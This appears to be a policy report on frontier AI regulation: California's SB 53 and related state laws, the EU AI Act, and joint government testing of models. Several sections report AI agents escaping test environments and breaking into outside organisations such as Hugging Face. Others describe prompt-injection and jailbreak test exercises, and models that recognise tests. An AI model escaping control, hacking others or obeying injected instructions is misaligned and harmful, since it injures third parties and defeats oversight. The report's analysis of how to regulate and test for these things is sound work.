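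The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The company publishes it within 30 days, with redactions. The auditor checks compliance with the law's disclosure rules and the company's own framework but doesn't judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company with a weak one could pass every year.

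### Which phases the laws reach

Unusually, these laws apply before a model is released. They cover a company once it begins training a model large enough to qualify, and they require its framework to address the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. SB 53 is broader on internal use than OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, because it gives a model getting around oversight as only one example of those risks.

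SB 53 also requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office. In New York and Illinois, the authorities must approve any different schedule. A government could learn from these summaries about a model that its developer never planned to release, like the OpenAI model behind the July break-in at Hugging Face.

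State officials would not necessarily learn much from the summaries, or learn it in time. The company writes both the assessment and the summary, and SB 53 gives officials no right to examine the model. OpenAI's July and September incidents fell within the same calendar quarter, so a company that reported at the end of each quarter could have had both incidents before its next summary was due.

The laws require less during deployment and maintenance. A company must publish a new report when it substantially modifies a model, but its own framework determines which changes count as substantial. Incident reports cover released models, but they rarely cover gradual harm, such as that from a flattering chatbot. The laws also place no duties on deployers, so none of them would require a hospital that installed the triage tool from the opening example to validate or monitor it.

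### California's first year

Little is publicly known about the results of SB 53. Developers and the public can report incidents through a confidential portal, described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The state has not published a count of these reports, and the law exempts them from public-records requests. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without company names. If the first summary contains no incidents, readers will not know whether the year was safe, companies failed to report, or the law's definition of an incident was too narrow.

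The Hugging Face hack is already good evidence that the definition is too narrow. Hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems, but the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The known damage did not include deaths, injuries or anything close to $1 billion in losses. California therefore had no right under SB 53 to a report on one of the clearest failures of control so far.

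OpenAI then asked California for a stronger law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the original law.

The duty to keep published promises has been publicly tested once, though not in court. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI might have violated SB 53 when it released its Astra models. The group said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation does not establish a violation, but it shows how the law can let outsiders check a developer's conduct against a specific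 promise.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026), and he sued the company on 16 November 2026. The central claim is that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards, according to Holtzclaw's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) and LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

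SB 53 contains no general duty to have adequate safeguards. To win a case under it, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke its own framework, failed to produce a required document or report, or misled the public. Any broader claim would have to rest on other laws, which SB 53 leaves in force. No company is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53.

### Whether disclosure is enough

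In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting such laws into practice. It describes a dilemma for governments, which may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed to harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence on which to base later laws.

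The guide identifies several choices that will determine how well this works. One is which companies to cover. A revenue threshold spares small firms but would also exempt a little-known company with a dangerous model from most of the duties. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. A second choice is how much detail to expect in a framework, since detail makes a promise easier to check but may help attackers or competitors. A third is how to sort incident reports by urgency, which will become harder if California widens its definition and receives many more of them.

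Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a critical first step. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome. One writer now works for the Office of Emergency Services, another for Anthropic, and one adviser for OpenAI.

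The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also supports the basic design. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. According to Stanford Law School's more critical analysis, managing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance and demonstrated abilities, whereas SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions".

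The events of 2026 support part of each argument. A detailed list of required safeguards written in 2025 might well have missed the way OpenAI's agents escaped. But lawmakers don't need technical foresight to require a report when a model breaks into another company's systems. Disclosure rules that omit such events also fail to produce the evidence that justifies having those rules.

California's government now wants to go well beyond disclosure. On 18 November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented recommendations that would have the state:

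- set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment
- require reports of more kinds of incident
- make companies prepare verified ways to shut their models down, with power for the state to order a shutdown in an emergency
- be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

Newsom has also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The recommendations still need legislation.

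A state shutdown order would probably have come too late to stop OpenAI's faulty run of 20 September. The power to give orders matters more when a company knows about a danger and refuses to stop.

Lawmakers introduced several bills on 7 December. In *RTFB*, a commentary on two of them, Mowshowitz (2026) expects AB 1 to bring SB 53 closer to "what it should have been in the first place". SB 27 is much more aggressive. It would limit the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models in AI research. It could also allow the government to limit how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz endorses both bills, but would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year earlier, fearing that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively.

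### States or Congress

One argument for a federal law is that people in different states use the same AI models. A developer cannot sensibly train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state may end up setting national policy. Federal agencies also have classified information about weapons and hostile countries that the three state offices lack.

State leaders reply that Congress has not acted. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been "unwilling", the Daily Herald reported. California Governor Gavin Newsom made much the same complaint in November. Federal testing before release remains voluntary, so removing the state laws without replacing them would leave developers with fewer legal duties.

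So far, complaints about a confusing patchwork of state rules apply only weakly to these three laws. Their definitions are nearly identical, and a company that meets the 72-hour deadline also meets California's. California and New York can also let companies follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's own. Illinois can do this for its whole Act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

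A national system could improve the handling of reports. A company that has a serious incident may soon have to notify authorities in three states, and the laws do not create a common channel between those authorities. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include another state. California and Illinois allow sharing with their own legislatures and governors, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but do not clearly mention other states. In the Cruise case, the agency that could suspend the company's permits did not get the crucial video from the agency that had received it.

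The argument against a patchwork of state laws would be stronger if California passed SB 27. Three similar reporting duties add some paperwork for a company, but SB 27's limit on research could slow development for everyone because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California. It would also push companies to move the work elsewhere. A federal limit would give them less reason to move it to another state.

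Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, and SB 53 does not apply where this happens. President Trump tried to restrain the states with an executive order shortly before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so lasting pre-emption would require an act of Congress or a court ruling that a state law conflicts with existing federal law.

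Congress has not passed a law blocking state regulation of AI-model development. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would create a federal framework and block state and local laws that specifically regulate AI-model development for three years. As of early December 2026, nobody had formally introduced it. The draft could conflict with some of California's new proposals on testing and controlling development. Its effect on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would depend on whether the final wording counts publishing and reporting duties as regulation of model development.

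## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union (EU) has a single AI law, while the US Congress has yet to pass one. The AI Act of 2024 binds companies in all 27 member states and foreign developers that sell there. National authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

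The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over models on 2 August 2026. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on the same day, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus.

### A hiring tool under the high-risk rules

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and 50 employers use it. The main danger is that it ranks some groups unfairly low, and rejected applicants are unlikely to notice. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, would normally supervise such a tool.

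| Duty | Who must carry it out | Outside body involved | Start date for hiring tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management and testing (Article 9) | Software company | Market surveillance authority, after the tool is on sale | 2 December 2027 |
| Automatic logs (12) | Company builds them in; company and employers keep them | Same | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight (14) | Company designs for it; employers assign staff | Same | 2 December 2027 |
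| Conformity assessment (43) | Company | None before sale | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Deployer's duties (26) | Employer | Market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 |
| Post-market monitoring (72) | Company | Same | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Serious-incident reports (73) | Company | Authority of the country where the incident occurred | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Reassessment after a substantial modification (43) | Whoever makes the change | None before the new version goes on sale | 2 August 2026 on paper |

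Before the sale, the company must identify and reduce the risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It must test the tool against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance (*Article 9*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Act lets the company choose the number. It might decide, for example, that the tool must shortlist women at no less than 90% of the rate for equally qualified men.

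The tool must record its activity automatically, and whoever controls the logs must keep them for at least six months. Its design must also let a person understand its limits, disregard its ranking and stop it. Even with such a design, if a recruiter reads only the top 20 of 400 applications, nobody is checking whether the tool was wrong about the other 380.

The company then assesses whether the tool meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, a notified body, which is an independent organisation approved by a national authority, takes part in this assessment. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently need one. The company therefore checks its own hiring tool, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark to show that the tool conforms with EU rules, and registers it in an EU database. American carmakers certify their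 own vehicles in much the same way.

Once the tool is in use, the employer has duties too. It must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the tool, and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", in the wording of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. It must tell applicants that a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Before using the tool on its own staff, for promotions for instance, it must tell them and their representatives. An adviser writing for the privacy association IAPP reports that many deployers read the rules and conclude that these duties are the vendor's job.

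### Why the developer has to pool the evidence

A single employer may be unable to detect unfair ranking. If the tool shortlists 20% of men and 14% of women with similar qualifications, an employer would need about 600 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. An employer with 100 applicants of each sex a month would take six months to reach that number, while the 50 employers together would reach it within four days.

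Article 72 makes the developer responsible for post-market monitoring. The developer must collect and analyse evidence from its customers for as long as the tool is in use. The findings feed into the risk management that began before the sale. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the hiring rules start.

Pooling data on ethnic origin or disability is harder because such data counts as sensitive personal data. The Omnibus lets developers and deployers process it to detect bias, but only if other data would not suffice, and they may not pass it to anyone else. An employer that used this permission would probably have to send the developer anonymous totals instead of individual records.

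If the tool seriously harms someone, the developer must report it. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination counts even if nobody is injured. None of the three American state laws would require the developer to report such discrimination. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the developer has 15 days to report the incident after it or the employer becomes aware of it. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. The developer must investigate, but may not alter the tool in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authorities.

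When the reporting deadline starts may matter more than its length. A gap in shortlisting rates does not establish discrimination, and a company could spend months arguing that the gap reflects experience or qualifications. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns, but the warnings would come late if companies reported only proven breaches. The law firm Freshfields explains that, under the draft, an employer takes over the developer's reporting duties if the developer has not answered it within 24 hours.

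### When a change requires a new assessment

The company must repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, defines this as a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the company assessed the tool.

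Quarterly retraining of the hiring tool within limits that the company described at the start would not count as a substantial modification, but using the tool to decide whom to dismiss would. This approach resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans for medical devices, except that the FDA reviews those plans and the company approves its own.

An employer can also legally become the developer. If it sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants, it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose and must meet the developer's duties itself. The chatbot's maker must then share documentation, known failures and technical access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that its product is not to be turned into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough to exempt the maker, which would leave the employer responsible for a system it cannot properly examine.

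### Which duties apply now

None of these duties binds the hiring company yet. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 9, 12, 14 and 26. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 43, 72 and 73 are outside those sections and kept their original date of 2 August 2026. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines which systems are high-risk was postponed, so in practice they cover no systems until December 2027.

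The Act does not cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Selling one unit by then is enough, and the company can keep selling the same model. Private employers could therefore use a hiring tool launched in November 2027 for years without it ever meeting the requirements. Tools intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

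This exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even if a redesign would make the tool fairer. It will matter less for software that changes often. EU laws on discrimination and data protection already give job applicants some protection, but those laws do not require the tests and monitoring described here.

### The rules for general-purpose models

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, these risks include chemical, biological and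 nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, translates these duties into more specific steps. Companies that sign it write a safety framework, normally bring in outside evaluators, and send the AI Office a report on each model. The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on an incident, many of which match those for high-risk systems:

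| Event | High-risk system (Article 73) | General-purpose model with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Unlawful practice that harms people across several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
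| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

An attack like the one on Hugging Face could qualify as a cybersecurity breach although nobody was hurt. California's law did not cover it.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, and Meta refused. A company can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but the Commission can still find against it. The Omnibus states in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, that such codes do not create a presumption of compliance, although *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes the Code as creating one.

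Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents from a model's developer, evaluate the model directly or through outside experts, and require the developer to fix a problem. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Before then it needed developers' consent to test models, as British and US federal testers still do. According to The Next Web, it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

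Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, far more than the American state laws allow for a violation. A lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation is a separate offence.

### How responsibility is divided

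Each member state has market surveillance authorities. For products such as medical devices, these are usually the regulators that already supervise those products. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the law consistently, but it does not supervise companies. Notified bodies assess systems that need an outside check before sale.

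The AI Office supervises all general-purpose models. The Omnibus also gave it sole responsibility for many systems built on a model from the same company or group, and for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Who supervises a tool therefore depends on who made the model inside it:

| Example | Supervisor of the tool | Supervisor of the general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
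| A software company builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model | National authority | AI Office |
| OpenAI builds a hiring tool on its own model | AI Office | AI Office |
| A software company builds a hospital triage tool on OpenAI's model | National medical-device authority | AI Office |
| OpenAI builds a hospital triage tool on its own model | National medical-device authority | AI Office |

Employers and hospitals remain under national supervision in all four cases, unless they belong to the same corporate group as the developer. The national regulator still supervises the triage tool because the AI Office's new responsibility excludes AI in regulated products. It also excludes AI for critical infrastructure and courts, and some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

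Leaving medical devices to regulators who understand medicine is sensible, but it creates a gap between the medical-device authority and the AI Office. Suppose OpenAI updated its model and the triage tool started to miss heart attacks. The medical-device authority could take the tool off the market, but it would have no power over the model. The AI Office could examine the model, but might see no systemic risk in the failure of one hospital tool. It might also hear about the failure late, because deaths and injuries involving medical devices are reportable under the device rules instead of Article 73.

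The Act has two remedies for such gaps. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's developer the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. A national authority that cannot get information about a model can ask the AI Office to obtain it, and the AI Office has up to 30 days to pass it on. But for a hiring tool built on another company's model, the authority must act within seven days of an incident report, so it may have to decide whether to suspend the tool before it knows whether the model was at fault.

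Putting both parts under the AI Office removes this problem but creates others. If a national authority suspects that OpenAI's own hiring tool breaks the law, it can ask the AI Office to act, but may wait four months to learn whether the Office will do so. Incident reports about such a tool also go to the AI Office, which must forward the relevant information to the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. If the tool discriminated against applicants in Portugal and the representative was in Ireland, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority, but the Omnibus does not expressly require it to inform the Portuguese one.

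### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of the Commission's new powers concerns the break-ins of summer 2026. The Commission is looking into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and broke into three outside organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* on 31 July, two days before the powers began, that the Commission was talking to both companies.

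By early September, the Commission had taken the first known formal step, asking selected developers, which it did not name, for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The office asked about outside evaluation, the monitoring of models in use, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

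Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU. On the record, it said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

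### Whether the Act covers testing before release

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a strong defence. The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Both break-ins happened during tests, and legal experts doubted in October that the Act covered them. The defence looks strongest for the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI never planned to release it.

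The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the requirements. An accidental escape in which a model breaks into another company does not fit that definition well, even though it happens in the real world.

The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. On this view, a company that already sells powerful models in the EU must manage the dangers of how it develops and tests them. People familiar with the Commission's preparations similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies can reply that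 Article 55 concerns particular models, and that a model nobody has placed on the market is outside the Act.

The exemption, as worded, covers only activity before a model's release, so it would not apply if a company was testing a model it had already released in the EU. The Commission therefore needs to establish which models were involved in each break-in and when each was released.

A broad reading of the exemption would protect ordinary research, including academic work and harmless early experiments, from rules written for products. It would also mean that the Act doesn't cover some models during their most dangerous period. The EU's Court of Justice could eventually decide how broadly the exemption applies if a company challenged a fine, but lawmakers could resolve the matter sooner by limiting the exemption for models above a certain level of ability.

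### Objections about cost and secrecy

Companies complained that the high-risk rules would be expensive to follow before technical standards explained how to meet them. EU lawmakers accepted much of this. The Omnibus acknowledges that late standards and late preparations by national authorities had made the burden heavier than expected, and that keeping the original date could raise costs significantly. The rules for hiring tools were delayed by 16 months. Smaller companies can also use simpler documentation and face lower limits on fines.

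The delay is reasonable insofar as it spares companies from paying for compliance work they would have to redo once the standards arrive. But it also leaves applicants less protected, because employers can keep using ranking tools that nobody has had to test under the Act. The delay also does not address the exemption for older tools, which would remain even if every standard were finished on time.

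Meta objected that the Code for general-purpose models created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission may also face political pressure from the United States. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke a similar response, which gives the Commission a reason to settle for promises of better safeguards.

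Secrecy is a more serious concern for developers. The Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, and the AI Office must respect confidential information when it publishes decisions about AI systems. A regulator could therefore read evidence like that which Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, and do so without revealing it to competitors. The public would still have to trust the regulator's judgement.

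Martino Lena raises the opposite concern, that the AI Office will receive plenty of documents and still miss the judgements behind them. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's abilities, for example, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the tasks it refused. This is cautious because it is more likely to overstate a dangerous ability than to miss one. Another developer could count refusals as failures, and its lower scores would look reassuring. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices and to require an explanation at each one. This would make companies' results easier to compare without forcing them to use the same method. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

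## International joint testing and proposals for an international body

The EU can enforce its AI Act in 27 countries, but no organisation has similar power over AI worldwide. So far, government institutes test models together and try to agree on methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### The International Network

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources traces it to a statement of intent released at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The members first met in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025 and made the UK the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts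 to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The Network can compare methods and publish guidance, but it cannot obtain a model, order a test, set a pass mark or stop a release, and no member has to follow its advice. Its ten member governments have different interests, and they can agree more easily on how to score an answer than on how much risk to accept. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), for example, says that the American centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the group and describes countering authoritarian influence as one of its aims.

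### Why three institutes got different scores

In a November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They gave it school mathematics problems and a reading test that included unanswerable questions. The reading score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer that answer contains.

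| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Mathematics, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap in mathematics scores to limits on answer length and to the code that extracted the final answer. The teams found this only by sharing their code and reading the transcripts together. The reading scores differed because the teams wrote different prompts. The US team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompt, while the other two teams used basic prompts.

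Both approaches to the reading test were valid. Testing with basic instructions shows roughly what a casual user would get, while testing with a refined prompt better measures what the model can do. But if a law had set a pass mark of 80, the same model would have passed in Washington and failed in London and Singapore.

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

The February 2025 exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. The institutes gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

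Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. Human reviewers also found errors in the automated grades, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Few national institutes could have found these errors alone, because few employ people who can judge harmful content in both Telugu and Korean.

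The results in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) come from a single run in each language, and some languages had very few reviewers. The paper also warns readers not to treat the results as a sign that either model tested was "safe or appropriate for release".

### The 2025 exercise on agents

The largest joint testing exercise covered AI agents, and the Network published the results alongside a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on hacking.

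In Singapore's part, two agents each attempted 156 tasks in every language. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a web page or message the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The remaining tasks were entirely harmless. An agent passed if it refused the harmful request, ignored the hidden instruction or completed the harmless task.

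One agent passed an average of 46% of the tasks across the languages, and the other passed 23%. The best results in the earlier exercise on conversations reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so they do not measure how much safety a model loses when it acts as an agent, but the gap is large enough to suggest that safeguards built for conversation do not work well for agents.

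The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. In English, the agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks, often because they misused a tool. In Farsi, Canada's team found that the agents often began a harmful task and then failed to finish it. A regulator that saw only the pass rate could mistake this incompetence for caution. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improved.

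Small differences between languages mean little in this exercise. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so chance could easily explain why the result for Hindi was three points below the result for English.

Grading was harder than it had been for conversations. The two judge models disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language. For example, both models classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. People also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

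In the hacking part, the British, Australian and EU teams ran two other models on 40 professional-level security puzzles and 79 easier ones. They gave each model ten attempts at every puzzle and varied one setting at a time. Most changes to the prompt or tools made little difference, but the choice of puzzles mattered far more. With the standard settings, the better model solved about 68% of the easier puzzles and 11% of the harder ones.

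Allowing ten attempts at a puzzle helped reveal skills that a single attempt could have missed. On about half of the easier puzzles, each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Faults in the tests also made the models look weaker. The instructions for one puzzle named a file that did not exist, which spoiled four of the ten attempts. Signs of similar faults, such as missing files or failed connections, appeared in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's.

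Shared testing methods need regular revision because findings can go out of date. Doubling the amount of text that the models could process on each puzzle barely raised their scores, so a tester might have chosen the lower limit to save money. UK AISI's later findings about such limits show that this would be a mistake with newer agents.

South Korea and Singapore later ran a joint exercise on one of the problems the agents had revealed. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* covers ordinary office and customer service work, where an agent can leak data even when nobody is attacking it.

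### The first best-practice document

The Network completed its first guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is written for outside evaluators who use existing tests and let software grade the answers. It asks them to:

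- decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure
- check that the chosen test measures it, and that the model has not already seen the questions
- improve their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another
- compare the automated grades with human ones on a representative sample
- keep full records of settings, inputs and outputs, and read transcripts for signs of cheating or of a model that recognises the test.

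An evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt until the score on one set of questions rises may only have fitted the prompt to those questions. The guidance therefore uses separate sets, and suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final result.

This makes the final result less precise. Keeping a quarter of a 300-question test leaves 75 questions. For a model that answers 80% correctly, the margin of error grows from about 4.5 percentage points to 9, enough to hide most of the differences the institutes found in 2024. The guidance acknowledges that the number of questions matters more than the percentage, so an evaluator with thousands of questions can avoid the problem.

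The document does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, or how to interpret results. Most of what went wrong in 2026 involved these topics. An evaluator could follow every step and learn nothing about whether a model would break out of a test environment, as an OpenAI model did. Two governments could also follow it, get identical scores and disagree about whether to allow a release. The Network plans to work on agents next.

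### Kimi K3, a model from outside the Network

China has some of the world's leading AI developers but is not a member of the Network. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They did not need an agreement with the Chinese government, because Moonshot had released the model on 16 July. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download the weights by 27 July.

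In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is the better guide.

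The institutes also asked Kimi K3 to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. It never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. A result of 0 out of 41 is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 7% on similar flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

Two governments learned a good deal from the test about a foreign model within a week of its release. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they based their overall estimate of the model's hacking ability on a single benchmark. They could not examine earlier versions, Moonshot's internal tests or its controls during training.

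The two governments also could not delay the release of the weights. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published them, so other people can now run the model on their own computers.

Access to a model before its release depends on the developer. With the companies' consent, the US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. The partnership proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked for new models to be kept from the British institute.

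### China's position and the United Nations

China's official documents support testing and international cooperation, preferably through the United Nations. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for a testing and assessment system based on risk levels. It also supports talks within the UN on an international AI institution and opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 adds a call to share information about safety risks. Neither document offers foreign evaluators access to unreleased Chinese models.

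China and the United States have begun direct talks on AI. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes AI as a major topic of Xi Jinping's three-day visit to the White House in September. The talks could lead to shared tests, but neither government has announced any.

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in 2025, neither of which tests models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses existing research. It released a preliminary report in July 2026 and has begun to publish thematic briefs. The panel must present its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy.

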